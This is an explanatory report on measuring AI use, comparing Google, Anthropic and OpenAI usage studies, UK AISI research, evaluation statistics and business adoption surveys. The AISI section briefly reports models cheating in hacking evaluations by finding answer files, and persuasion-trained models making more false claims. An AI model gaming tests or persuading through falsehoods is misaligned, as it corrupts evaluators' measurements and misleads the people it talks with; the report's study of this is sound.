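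The thresholds also make the result depend on sample size. If Google had sampled twice as many conversations, some tasks with 15 users would have passed 25, and AI use would have looked deeper without anyone using it more. Misclassification can have the same effect, because the average cluster contains about 27 interactions and a single misplaced cluster can bring an unused task up to the threshold. Iscenko and colleagues prefer to count whether a task appears at all, which they consider more robust to errors than counting how often it appears. They are surely right for common tasks, but one or two errors can change whether a rare task is counted.

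In the March edition of its index, Anthropic (2026) estimated that in 49% of jobs, at least a quarter of the tasks had been done with Claude, compared with about 30% in ATLAS. But Anthropic's figure combines tasks from several reports, while Google's covers one fortnight and uses a stricter privacy rule.

Both companies infer the occupation from the task, but people often do tasks from other occupations. Anthropic linked a survey of Claude users to their usage and found that managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. This mismatch complicates Google's finding that occupations with 1% higher median pay have about 2.7% more AI use per worker. For example, a shop assistant who asks Gemini to analyse sales figures may add to the count for financial analysts.

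The results for broad types of task are more reliable, since 70% of the test clusters were assigned to the right type. Non-routine cognitive tasks, such as hypothesis testing or creative design, make up 35% of the tasks in O\*NET but 65% of work interactions with Gemini. Manual tasks make up 28% of O\*NET and about 5% of interactions. Even so, more than 10,000 conversations were about car mechanics' work, such as rewiring a vehicle or inspecting parts for wear.

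In those conversations, the AI gave information and the mechanic did the repair. *Working with AI*, a 2025 Microsoft study of its chatbot Copilot, separates these two roles. Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues classified 200,000 conversations by both what the user was trying to do and what the AI did. If a mechanic asks how to test an alternator, the user's goal is a repair and the AI's action is teaching. ATLAS records the mechanic's task, but that doesn't mean the AI did a mechanic's work. Because the AI was teaching, the conversation may be relevant to people who train mechanics.

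More than 86% of conversations in the app and AI Mode were outside work, with leisure (26%) and education (21%) the largest categories. Activities in which Google saw some AI use fill 98% of Americans' waking hours, but this includes eating and watching television, where use is slight. Comparing an activity's share of conversations with its share of time is more informative. Government services and civic obligations take up almost twenty times as large a share of Americans' non-work conversations as of their non-work time.

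### What "under 10%" refers to

Google had Gemini give each work cluster one of five labels to find out whether people hand tasks over to AI or share them with it: task automation, partial drafting, review and refinement, ideation and strategy, or information retrieval and learning. Task automation means the user asks the AI to do the core task, or a major part of it, from start to finish. Iscenko and colleagues found task automation in "less than 10% of AI conversations in non-routine cognitive work".

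The denominator is therefore conversations about non-routine cognitive tasks. For routine cognitive tasks, which follow rules that someone could write down, the figure is more than 25%. Axios instead reported that less than 10% of Gemini interactions seemed to be aimed at automating non-routine cognitive work, which makes the denominator all Gemini use. Google's own summary, *Understanding the AI economy* (Iscenko and Strand, 2026), says that less than 10% of interactions about non-routine cognitive tasks "fully automate tasks", but the label describes what users asked for, and nobody checked whether they got it.

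A rough figure for all work use follows from the mix of tasks. Non-routine cognitive tasks account for 65% of work interactions and routine cognitive tasks for 21%, so the share that aims at automation is about

0.65 × 0.10 + 0.21 × 0.25 ≈ 0.12,

or 12%, plus a little from interpersonal and manual tasks, where automation is rarer still. This is only an estimate, because the 10% is a ceiling and the 25% is a floor. The quantity that Axios described is much smaller. At most 6.5% of work interactions (0.65 × 0.10) aim to automate non-routine cognitive work, and only 13.5% of conversations in the app and AI Mode are work. If work in those two products has the same mix of tasks, the answer is under 1%.

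The 10% figure may be too low. Suppose that in a cluster of 27 conversations, eight users hand over the whole task and 19 want a partial draft. Gemini labels the cluster "partial drafting", so the eight are counted as partial drafting too. Since automation is usually the minority, labelling by cluster probably understates it. Iscenko and colleagues acknowledge that a cluster can mix several intents and call the approach preliminary. Their validation tests don't cover this label.

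### Why the companies' figures differ

Anthropic reports several times as much automation as Google, and the shares of work use are almost as far apart.

| Product | Unit | Work use | Automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini app and AI Mode, April 2026 | Conversation | 13.5% | About 12% of work use, including the free API |
| Claude.ai, November 2025 to February 2026 | Conversation | 46% | 45% of all use |
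| Anthropic's API, 2025 | Request | Not reported | 77% of business use |
| ChatGPT consumer plans, June 2025 | Message | 27% | Not measured |

The 46% for Claude.ai comes from subtracting the personal use (42%) and coursework (12%) that Anthropic reported for February. Iscenko and colleagues quote the 45% from Anthropic's January 2026 edition, and the API figure comes from the September 2025 edition. Hart of The Verge reported the ChatGPT result from *How People Use ChatGPT*, OpenAI's 2025 study of messages. Microsoft's study is not in the table because its main result is a score for each occupation.

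Some of the difference in work use comes from the products and their users. AI Mode is part of a search engine, while 35% of Claude.ai conversations involve computing and mathematical tasks. Early users also tend to be more technical than later ones. Claude users who signed up a year ago devote 38% of their conversations to personal matters, compared with 44% for the newest users. ChatGPT seems to have moved further in the same direction, as work fell from 47% to 27% of its messages in the year to June 2025. The number of work messages still rose if total messages grew by more than three-quarters.

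OpenAI counts messages while Google counts conversations, which also affects the share of use classed as work. Iscenko and colleagues found that work conversations have more turns than others in every region, so OpenAI's method gives a higher work share than Google's would for the same use. For example, if someone has a ten-message conversation about a contract and a two-message conversation about a recipe, work makes up half of the conversations but 83% of the messages. OpenAI also defines work more loosely. In its prompt, which the GitHub user cipherself has copied out, OpenAI asks whether the latest message seems related to "doing some work/employment" and does not exclude job hunting.

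OpenAI has since turned the study into a regular series called Signals. According to OpenAI (2026), the series leaves out users who give their age as under 18 and those who have opted out of having their data used for training, and it adds a little random noise to the statistics so that nobody can identify an individual from them. Signals sorts messages into asking (for information or advice), doing (having ChatGPT produce something) and expressing (neither), none of which is the same as automation.

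Different definitions probably account for most of the gap between the two companies' automation figures. Anthropic counts a conversation as automated if the user gives an instruction and then either leaves Claude to carry it out or only sends back corrections. Google's criterion is whether the AI is doing the whole of an occupational task. The table applies each company's published definitions to four invented requests.

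| Request | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate this document | Automation | Automation | Doing |
| Edit my email, then make it more casual | Review and refinement | Automation | Doing |
| Draft a report that I'll fill with figures | Partial drafting | Automation | Doing |
| Help me understand this tax rule | Information and learning | Augmentation | Asking |

A quarter of these requests count as automation under Google's definition and three-quarters under Anthropic's. The gap comes from the definitions rather than from an error by either company. Google's definition is closer to what people mean when they worry about their jobs, because a worker whose emails Claude edits still has to write them. Anthropic's is easier to apply because it depends only on how the user and Claude divided the work in the conversation, while applying Google's requires guessing how much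 of the task the user does elsewhere.

A change within one series should be easier to interpret than a difference between companies. The augmentation share on Claude.ai was 57% in the first Economic Index in early 2025, and PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports 52% for November 2025 and 53% for February 2026. The API trend is harder to interpret, because Anthropic describes coding work as moving from Claude.ai to more automated workflows in the API, yet the measured share of automation there fell sharply between November and February. PPC Land attributes the fall to a shift in how workflows are classified, which is plausible because Claude Code splits a job into many small API calls and the classifier labels each one as a separate task.

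The two companies also draw different conclusions. Iscenko and colleagues find no support in their data for the claim that AI is about to automate white-collar work on a massive scale. Anthropic expects tasks moving to the API to signal "more imminent transformation" in the jobs concerned. Google's data can't do much to settle this. Companies that automate a process at scale usually pay for API access, but Google doesn't log the text of paid API requests, so the API part of its sample includes only free ones.

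### What the logs leave out

Chat logs don't show whether an answer was useful, so Iscenko and colleagues had to assume a benefit to value AI's help at home. They estimate that if it saves people half an hour a week, it could be worth about $100 billion a year in the United States. Anthropic has tried to measure usefulness more directly by asking Claude whether each conversation succeeded. Users who had signed up at least six months earlier succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than newer users, and about 3 points more often on the same kinds of task. They may have learned to use Claude better, or people who got poor results may have left. Claude is also judging its own work, and it can't know what happened afterward, such as whether an accountant found a mistake.

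The logs also omit non-users and rival products, so someone who uses Gemini for recipes and Claude for work appears in them as a purely domestic user. To compare countries, Iscenko and colleagues adjust for Gemini's popularity using data on how much web traffic each chatbot sends to other sites. After this adjustment, a country with 1% higher GDP per person has about 0.9% more AI conversations per person. The traffic data cover the Gemini app but not AI Mode, so the adjustment assumes that AI Mode's popularity follows the app's.

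For the automation figures, ATLAS's most important omission is business and agentic use. Besides paid API requests, it leaves out Google Workspace, Gemini Enterprise and the coding tool Antigravity. Strand told Axios that the team would love to use data from the business products, but that "it just wasn't even an option for us", because Google keeps no logs for them. The team still plans to study corporate and agentic use in later editions. OpenAI acknowledges in *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) that Signals also leaves out its enterprise and education products and its coding agent, Codex, and so understates use at work and in education. OpenAI now publishes separate data on business customers, alongside the publicly downloadable files in Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues' *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (2026).

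Anthropic has more data on agents, which suggest that the omission is large. When people write a blog post or article with Claude in a chat or in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, the median conversation has 13 rounds of back-and-forth. The median Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt. Researchers who looked only at the chats would therefore conclude that writing with AI is highly collaborative. On a five-point scale of how much Claude decides for itself, Claude Code sessions score 0.37 points higher on average, and about two-thirds of the difference comes from people delegating more when they do the same tasks.

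In its June edition, Anthropic concedes that chat transcripts "no longer fully capture how people are using AI". It responds by recording what each conversation produces, sampling usage continuously instead of for a week at a time, and linking the logs to the survey of users. The linked sample has about 9,700 people, and those who delegate most to Claude are the most optimistic about their pay and job prospects. This may be because enthusiasts delegate more. The sample is also unusual. It excludes anyone with fewer than five sessions in about three weeks, about 30% of its members work in computing or mathematics, and only 12% are women.

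## The UK AI Security Institute's agenda and other government institutes

Governments don't have the user records that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI can study, so they have to ask people, run experiments, or collect public data. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has done more of this than most. It opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and by the end of 2025 it had studied more than 30 of the most advanced AI systems of their time.

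### How AISI chooses what to study

*Our Research Agenda*, which AISI published in May 2025, gives priority to risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, risks that the most advanced AI makes much worse, and problems that a government research body is best placed to solve. AISI works, for example, with the National Cyber Security Centre and the Home Office, which know things about attacks and crime that a university wouldn't. Because this work involves secrecy, AISI withholds part of its methods and objectives, so outsiders can't fully check whether it follows its own criteria.

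Six risk domains met the criteria: cyber misuse, dual-use science (scientific skills that could also help someone build a weapon), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Only the last two deal with what happens when large numbers of people use AI.

Even in these domains, AISI looks for serious harm. Its societal resilience team says in *Navigating the uncharted* that it starts with four risks: dependence on AI for critical decisions such as running an energy grid, emotional dependence, fraud and other crime, and instability in financial markets. The team also limits itself to harms it thinks it can track. It lists the labour market only as a broader interest.

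This makes sense if economists and statistical agencies study jobs. But a severity test works badly for harms that are slight for each person but affect nearly everyone. If AI advice made most of the country a little worse at judging evidence, nobody would report an incident, but the total damage could exceed that of a large fraud. AISI has since gone somewhat beyond its criteria. In February 2026 it described a pilot study, run alongside the government's Future of Work Unit, of how much AI raises productivity in common workplace tasks.

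### Tracking AI without the logs

The societal resilience team wants to map which sectors and groups use frontier AI and for which tasks, including uses that employers haven't approved. It plans to combine adoption data with interviews, case studies and field observation. A survey might show that 20% of control-room staff use chatbots, but researchers would probably need an interview to learn that one of them pastes meter readings into a chatbot at night.

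The team also uses public listings of software as a source. MCP servers are connectors that let an AI system use outside tools, such as a database or a payment service. For AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), researchers found more than 1,000 public finance servers among 27,899 listings. A language model, with human review, sorted these servers into five levels of autonomy, from reading a trusted data source to acting without restriction. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new finance servers let AI carry out actions, such as transferring cryptocurrency.

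AISI concludes in its summary that AI agents are "increasingly entrusted with high-stakes activities". This claim goes beyond the evidence, because the listings show only what developers have published, and a published tool may have no users. The listings also omit tools that banks build for themselves. The method is still valuable as an early warning because anyone can repeat it without a company's permission. In spring 2026 AISI published a larger analysis of 177,000 agent tools.

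### Persuasion in the laboratory and before an election

The human influence team mostly runs controlled studies in which people interact with an AI system. It is interested in open persuasion and deception, one-sided emotional bonds with chatbots, and influence that users don't notice. One of its experiments is a game in which a detective chats with another player and tries to guess that player's gender. The other player is told either to be honest or to lie, and an AI can take either role. The game lets researchers measure deception without harming anyone, but lying to a stranger with nothing at stake may not be much like real fraud.

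The team also surveyed more than a thousand people and found that most thought AI should disclose that it isn't human and refrain from expressing emotions. In June 2026 AISI released RealityTest, a benchmark of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when users ask. It covers five languages, in text and speech.

The team's best-known work is its persuasion experiments, published in *Science* in December 2025. Participants discussed a political issue with a language model. The researchers measured their attitudes before and after, and compared the change with a control group's. Larger models were more persuasive, but specialised training mattered more than size. AISI trained two open-source models to choose the replies that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. This added 2 to 3 percentage points to their persuasive effect, and combining it with training on examples of persuasive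 dialogue added more than 3. Small models trained this way could rival much larger ones, so an organisation with a modest budget could have a persuasive chatbot.

The most effective strategy was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, and models that did so made more false claims. AISI says that scale also tends to reduce accuracy, but its results are mixed. Among open-source models it had tuned in the same way, the larger ones were more accurate. Among models that companies had trained by their own methods, some of the newest were no more accurate than far smaller ones.

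A separate study examined how voters used chatbots before the 2024 general election. In a survey of nearly 2,500 UK voters, 32% of chatbot users said they had used one to research election topics in the week before the vote, equivalent to 13% of all eligible voters. AISI then ran two randomised trials to compare chatbots with internet search. Chatbots increased belief in accurate information and reduced belief in misinformation by almost exactly as much as internet search did. AISI calls the question open, because other researchers have found that AI can strengthen belief in misinformation.

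The two studies are compatible because in the persuasion experiments the model was trying to change people's minds, while in the election trials people were looking for information. The election result is reassuring about ordinary chatbots in 2024, but it is weak evidence about a chatbot whose operator has told it to persuade.

### From one conversation to an electorate

Suppose a laboratory study finds that one conversation with an AI moves people by 10 points on a 100-point scale of agreement with some policy, and a newspaper reports that AI can move public opinion by 10 points. The table adds conditions from outside the laboratory one at a time and shows how that figure changes. The 13% comes from AISI's survey, and the other values are invented.

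| Condition | Average shift across the electorate |
|---|---|
| Every voter has such a conversation | 10 points |
| Only the 13% who consult chatbots do | 1.3 points |
| One in ten of those chatbots tries to persuade | 0.13 points |
| Of these, 60% push one way and 40% the other | 0.026 points |
| Half the effect has faded by polling day | 0.013 points |

The newspaper's figure is almost 800 times too high under these assumptions. But the assumptions could easily understate the effect. If the company behind a dominant chatbot changed it to favour one side, nearly every conversation would push users the same way on the same day, and the shift would be 0.65 points even after half of it had faded. More people may also consult chatbots now than in 2024, and some will have many conversations. The experiment didn't test whether a shift in agreement with a policy changes any votes.

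So even a perfect laboratory estimate would provide only a small part of what the calculation needs. The calculation also depends on how many chatbots try to persuade people, and in which direction. That information has to come from real conversations, and the companies hold most of the records.

### Emotional reliance

AISI has better data on how common emotional reliance on AI is than on how it affects people. In its survey of 2,028 people chosen to match the UK census, 33% had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 12% did so at least once a week (8% weekly and 4% daily). For a sample of this size, the margin of error on the 33% is about 2 percentage points.

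The definition is a bigger source of doubt, because "social interaction" is a broad term. The products listed included voice assistants such as Alexa, so a person who had chatted with one once could count towards the third. Most of those who reported such use (58%) had used general-purpose assistants like ChatGPT, so monitoring only companion apps would miss much of this use.

To look for dependence, AISI studied a Reddit forum about the companion service Character.AI. The forum had more than two million users. During one outage, posts rose to more than 30 times the usual rate of about 33 an hour. Many users described anxiety, depression, restlessness or lost sleep. The study shows that some people react strongly when they lose access. It can't show how many, because users who weren't bothered had no reason to post, and any popular service draws complaints when it fails.

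Neither source shows whether the chatbots help or harm. Lonely people may seek out AI, or AI may keep people from seeing their friends, and a one-time survey would look the same in both cases. AISI says it has also run large randomised trials on the subject, but the findings it presents in the Trends Report come from the survey and the forum. Its agenda includes a similar question about whether AI advice on health, relationships and careers leaves people better or worse off. The answer will depend on what people would have done otherwise, because mediocre advice from a chatbot could help someone who would have asked nobody but leave someone who would have seen a doctor worse off.

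### The science of evaluations

AISI has a separate team that checks the quality of measurements, including the institute's own. In its agenda, AISI says that evaluation suffers from immature tools, "haphazard data analysis" and a lack of agreed methods. Evaluators often publish a model's score without saying how much of it could be luck.

A test contains only a sample of the questions that it might have contained. If a model answers a proportion p of n questions correctly, the usual 95% confidence interval is

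p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

If researchers drew many such samples, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the model's true success rate on questions of that kind. AISI's chemistry and biology tests each have just over 280 questions, while a benchmark for AI agents may have only 50 tasks because each task is expensive to build.

| Size of test | 95% interval around a score of 50% |
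|---|---|
| 50 tasks | 36% to 64% |
| 280 questions | 44% to 56% |
| 2,800 questions | 48% to 52% |

Suppose an older model solves 50% of the 50 tasks and its successor solves 60%. These results are compatible with any change from a 9-point fall to a 29-point rise if they are treated as two separate samples. Comparing the models task by task would usually narrow that range, but reporting a 10-point improvement would still be premature.

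In the Trends Report, AISI generally ran each task ten times per model. Ten runs of 280 questions give 2,800 answers, but they provide less information than 2,800 different questions would. If the model gets the same questions right every time, the repeats add nothing to what we know about how it would do on new ones, and the interval stays at 44% to 56%. Repeats reduce only the noise that comes from a model answering the same question differently from run to run.

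AISI is therefore developing hierarchical models, which analyse many tasks and AI systems together to estimate how hard each task is and how skilled each system is. Results from other systems can then inform the estimate for a system with few results of its own. In the United States, NIST, the government's standards institute, recommends a related family of methods. According to Executive Gov, NIST's view is that these methods can quantify uncertainty more precisely when analysts specify them correctly. That condition matters because if a new system has an unusual pattern of strengths, using results from older systems will make its estimate more precise but less accurate.

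Confidence intervals do not account for faults in the test itself. In 2026 AISI found that raising the limit on how much computing an agent may use changes its measured capability, and even how fast the field seems to be advancing. It also found cheating by models in all of its evaluations of hacking skills. An agent that finds the answer file will score very consistently, so its confidence interval will be narrow even though the test did not measure its skill.

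### The United States, the network and the EU

AISI's American counterpart, part of NIST, was first called the US AI Safety Institute and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, and has no permanent director, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Officials recently asked its staff to also report informally to the White House, which worries critics who want its findings to be independent.

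The centre concentrates on models and methods for testing them. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, by Keller, Steed and Bergman, describes NIST's aim as better measurement of performance, reliability and security. In July 2026 the centre and AISI jointly assessed the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. In October Scale AI released a benchmark of chemistry risks through a partnership with the centre (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). The centre gives less attention to persuasion, companionship and everyday reliance on AI, although NIST's separate ARIA programme studies AI in use.

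In August, Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular systems. The centre still publishes guidance on methods. On 24 November it requested comments on a draft about measuring uplift, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). This draft comes closer to measuring impact than the centre's earlier one on automated benchmarks.

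Both institutes belong to a network formed in November 2024 by Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. It was first called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The UK government announced the change in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

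The network's first guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is for independent evaluators who run existing tests that software can score. It advises them to define what they want to measure before choosing a test, and to check whether the test measures it (construct validity). It doesn't cover AI agents, uplift studies, tests of how models tend to behave, or the interpretation of results. An evaluator could therefore follow the whole guide without learning what a score means for the model's users.

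The network chose automated tests because new evaluators will probably run them first. NAAIMES acknowledges the danger that evaluators may drift towards testing whatever a machine can mark. Some members want to go further. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* argues for tests that reflect the setting in which people will use a system and how real users behave. France's institute recommends starting from the decision that a test will inform and asking which results would change it. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network's next priority is the capabilities of agents.

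The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate the most advanced general-purpose models, and the European Commission's AI Office supervises them. AISI has no such law behind it. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI can't compel a company to share a model and depends on developers' goodwill. Under the EU's Code of Practice for such models, evaluations must demonstrate internal validity (the result is sound for the conditions of the test), external validity (it also holds outside the test) and reproducibility. A developer could meet these demanding standards for testing a model without finding out how people use it, such as how many Europeans talk to its chatbot every night because they have nobody else to talk to.

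## Official statistics on who uses AI

Statistical agencies, central banks and polling companies can count AI users without access to developers' records, but their counts differ widely. In late 2026 the US Census Bureau estimated that 25% of American businesses used AI, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Gallup found in August that 53% of American employees used it. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI* and reported that 69% of firms used it.

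The executives answered between November 2025 and January 2026, when the Census figure was about 18%, so the gap between the two surveys of firms is even wider than it looks.

### Why the rates differ

The Census Bureau counts businesses and Gallup counts people, which matters because most businesses are tiny. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), reports that firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but account for 56% of employment. If all of these firms used AI and no others did, fewer than 1% of firms would use it, but more than half of all employees would work at a firm that did.

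Small changes in wording also have large effects. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that the bureau used to ask whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". The Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, notes that this leaves out a firm that uses AI only for marketing or accounts. Another complaint, in Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, was that a software company can't easily tell whether it produces "goods". (Ramp, which manages companies' expenses, publishes a rival index.)

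In November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI "in any business function", and the reported rate of use rose from 10% in September to 17.3%. Little of this increase can be new adoption, because the rate had risen by only about 4 points in the whole previous year. The rate rose by 159% in manufacturing and 47% in professional services, so manufacturers now seem less far behind than they did under the old question.

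The executives chose from a list of technologies that included robotics, autonomous vehicles and machine learning for data processing, so a firm whose only AI is a robot counts towards the 69%. Just 41% of firms used language models to generate text.

Gallup's 53% covers everyone who uses AI at work at least a few times a year. Only 32% use it a few times a week or more, and 16% use it daily. In another survey of American workers, reported in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026), 45.2% used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) for their jobs in May 2026, but for only 6.3% of all working hours. In a 40-hour week that is about two and a half hours per worker, or five and a half per user.

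Finally, a survey of firms can give each firm the same weight or weight it by its number of employees:

firm-weighted rate = Σ aᵢ / N

employment-weighted rate = Σ nᵢaᵢ / Σ nᵢ

Here aᵢ is 1 if firm i uses AI and 0 if it doesn't, nᵢ is its number of employees, and N is the number of firms.

Suppose ten firms employ 200 people in total. Firm A has 120 employees and uses a chatbot every day to answer customers. Firm B has 40 employees and uses image-recognition software once a month to count its stock, most recently three weeks ago. The other eight firms have five employees each. Firm C's owner wrote an advertisement with ChatGPT last week, and Firm D's owner uses it every few months to write tenders. The other six owners don't use AI, but some of their employees do without telling them. Across all ten firms, 100 employees use AI at least a few times a year, and 30 use it daily.

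| What the survey measures | Who counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that used AI to produce goods or services in the past two weeks | A | 10% |
| Firms that used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | A, C | 20% |
| The same, weighted by employment | A, C | 62.5% |
| Firms that use any AI technology, with no time limit | A, B, C, D | 40% |
| The same, weighted by employment | A, B, C, D | 85% |
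| Employees who use AI at least a few times a year | 100 people | 50% |
| Employees who use AI daily | 30 people | 15% |

The 85% includes everyone on A's payroll, even people who have never opened the chatbot.

In the real data, weighting explains only part of the gap. The rate is 78% in the American part of the executive survey and 18% in the Census Bureau's survey. Yotzov and colleagues present the 78% as a share of firms, but Allen describes it as employment-weighted, meaning that 78% of the workforce is at firms that use AI. He thinks the gap is probably due mainly to differences in samples and units of analysis. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a study of the Census survey, reports that employment weights raise the bureau's rate only to 32%, which accounts for 14 of the 60 points.

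The longer list of technologies doesn't explain the rest of the gap. Counting only language models lowers the executives' figure to 54%, still far above the Census Bureau's 32% for AI of any kind. The gap also seems unlikely to arise because the people who fill in the Census form don't know what their colleagues are doing. About one respondent in ten answers "don't know", but even if all of their firms used AI, the unweighted rate would reach only about 29%. At small firms, the boss probably fills in the form. Goldschlag cites an analysis by type of respondent which suggests that who answers makes only a modest difference.

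Executives may also exaggerate. Allen suggests that senior managers now feel pressure to present AI as an efficiency measure. Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* reports that only 41% of employees told Gallup in February 2026 that their organisation had integrated AI to improve its practices. Gallup's question is more demanding than asking whether the firm uses AI at all, and some employees won't know the answer, so the comparison with 78% is rough. Much of the gap remains unexplained. Allen advises using the Census survey for the share of businesses that use AI, a survey of workers for the share of people who do, and the executives' answers as an upper bound on how many people have access to AI at work.

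### What executives say about AI's effects

For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov and colleagues put the same questions to nearly 6,000 senior executives through four existing panels, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University in Australia. The American and British organisers recruit members by telephone, confirm what job they hold, and don't pay them. Such checks matter because impostors can make up as much as 80% of respondents in paid online surveys of specialised groups, according to earlier research the paper cites.

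Adoption was 78% in the United States, 71% in Britain, 65% in Germany and 59% in Australia. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. About 28% didn't use it at all, 41% used it for up to an hour, and 7% used it for more than five hours.

More than 90% said that AI had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89% said the same of productivity, which the survey defined as sales per employee. These figures include firms that don't use AI. If AI affected only the firms that use it, up to 14% of those firms saw a change in employment and about 16% saw a change in productivity. The Census survey found a very different rate of adoption but a similar effect on employment so far, with more than 95% of firms reporting no effect and the rest about evenly split between increases and decreases.

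The executives expected much more from the next three years.

| | Productivity | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect, past three years | +0.3% | About zero |
| Expected, next three years, all four countries | +1.4% | −0.7% |
| United States | +2.3% | −1.2% |
| Britain | +1.9% | −1.4% |
| Expected by US employees | +0.9% | +0.5% |

A 0.7% fall would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries by 2028. In a follow-up question to some of the British firms that expected cuts, executives said about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people. US employees, the only employees Yotzov and colleagues surveyed, expected AI to add jobs at their firms.

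The averages are less precise than they look. Respondents chose one of five answers, from a large negative effect to a large positive one, rather than giving a percentage. Yotzov and colleagues counted every small effect as 2.5% and every large effect (above 5%) as 7.5%. The 12% of firms that expect a large gain in productivity therefore contribute 0.9 percentage points (0.12 × 7.5) of the 1.4% forecast. If their gains averaged 10%, the forecast would be 1.7%.

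When executives on these panels predict their firm's sales and employment a year ahead, their predictions tend to match the results, which is some reason to take these forecasts seriously. But predicting next year's sales is easier than judging what AI alone will do to them over three years. American businesses have underestimated even their own AI adoption, since the latest Census rate was 2.3 percentage points higher than they had expected six months earlier. The forecasts also leave out firms that don't exist yet and any jobs that would follow from lower prices or higher incomes.

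Britain has the longest record. The Bank of England's Decision Maker Panel, which receives about 2,500 responses a month, has included questions on AI since February 2025. By the following winter, the share of firms using AI rose from 61% to 71%, and executives' own use rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week. The job losses firms expected from AI rose from 0.8% to 1.4% of employment.

The Bank's researchers can also match answers to company accounts, and they find that larger, more productive and better-paying firms are more likely to use AI. This doesn't show that AI made them productive, since productive firms may adopt new technology sooner. British adoption figures vary as much as American ones. The Office for National Statistics found that 9% of firms used AI in 2023, while the Institute of Directors, a business association, found that 49% did in 2025. Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat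 the questions in all four countries twice a year, which should at least show trends that aren't caused by changes in wording.

### Proposals for better statistics

Writing for the Economic Innovation Group, Goldschlag describes seven problems in measuring AI's economic effects. The disagreements over adoption illustrate several of them, such as which definition to use, how to distinguish occasional from intensive use, and whether to ask workers or firms. A worker can say how often she uses a chatbot but usually not why her employer laid off a colleague. What people mean by "AI" also changes as the technology does, so a question with fixed wording may not measure the same thing in 2028 as in 2024.

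His most worrying point is that firms will become worse at judging AI's effects. A company that adopts AI may also retrain its staff, buy new software and reorganise a department. If it has fewer employees three years later, its managers can't easily tell how many jobs it lost because of AI. Remote work may also explain some of the fall in employment in exposed occupations.

The existing federal surveys weren't designed for these questions.

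| Survey | What it covers on AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey (the source of the 25%) | Use in the past two weeks and expected use within six months | Only 10% to 15% of firms respond |
| Annual Business Survey | Detailed questions, in some years only | Results are about two years old when they appear |
| Annual Integrated Economic Survey | Spending on AI, due to begin with the 2025 edition | Results appear late |
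| Current Population Survey, of households | Nothing | Too small to study groups such as young programmers |

Goldschlag makes eleven recommendations. Some are simple, like asking firms detailed questions about AI every year and adding questions to the household survey. The most valuable would connect records the government already holds. States collect quarterly wage records for unemployment insurance, and the Census Bureau uses them to publish figures on hiring, departures and pay. These records cover millions of workers, but most do not list the worker's occupation. The bureau could take occupations from tax returns, or states could require employers to report them, as Washington State has begun to do.

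Statisticians could then link the wage records to firms' survey answers about AI. They could see, for example, whether accounting firms that adopted AI in 2025 hired fewer juniors in 2026 than those that didn't. This is close to what Humlum and Vestergaard did in Denmark, and it would have the same limitation, because firms that adopt AI may differ from others in ways the records don't show.

National accounts, from which governments calculate GDP, record AI hardware well. According to Lichtenberg, American investment in it is $697 billion a year above its 2022 level. The accounts are worse at measuring the benefits of using AI, especially at home. If someone drafts a will with a free chatbot instead of paying a lawyer $500, measured output falls by $500, even though the person has a will and keeps the money. In a 2026 blueprint for the Brookings Institution, a think tank, Christos Makridis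 and Erik Brynjolfsson propose adding data on AI investment and use to national statistics. They argue that the accounts underestimate AI's contribution partly because they miss this kind of household production. Goldschlag draws on this argument and suggests that the household survey ask about AI use at home. Such a survey could count the wills people draft with chatbots, but statisticians would still have to decide how to value them.

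Allen, at the Federal Reserve, followed his comparison of surveys with *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026), an inventory of public data. One gap he had identified in the earlier note was data on the price and quantity of the tokens of text that AI companies sell. Token sales would measure how intensively customers use AI, which a yes-or-no question can't, but like agent hours they wouldn't measure results.

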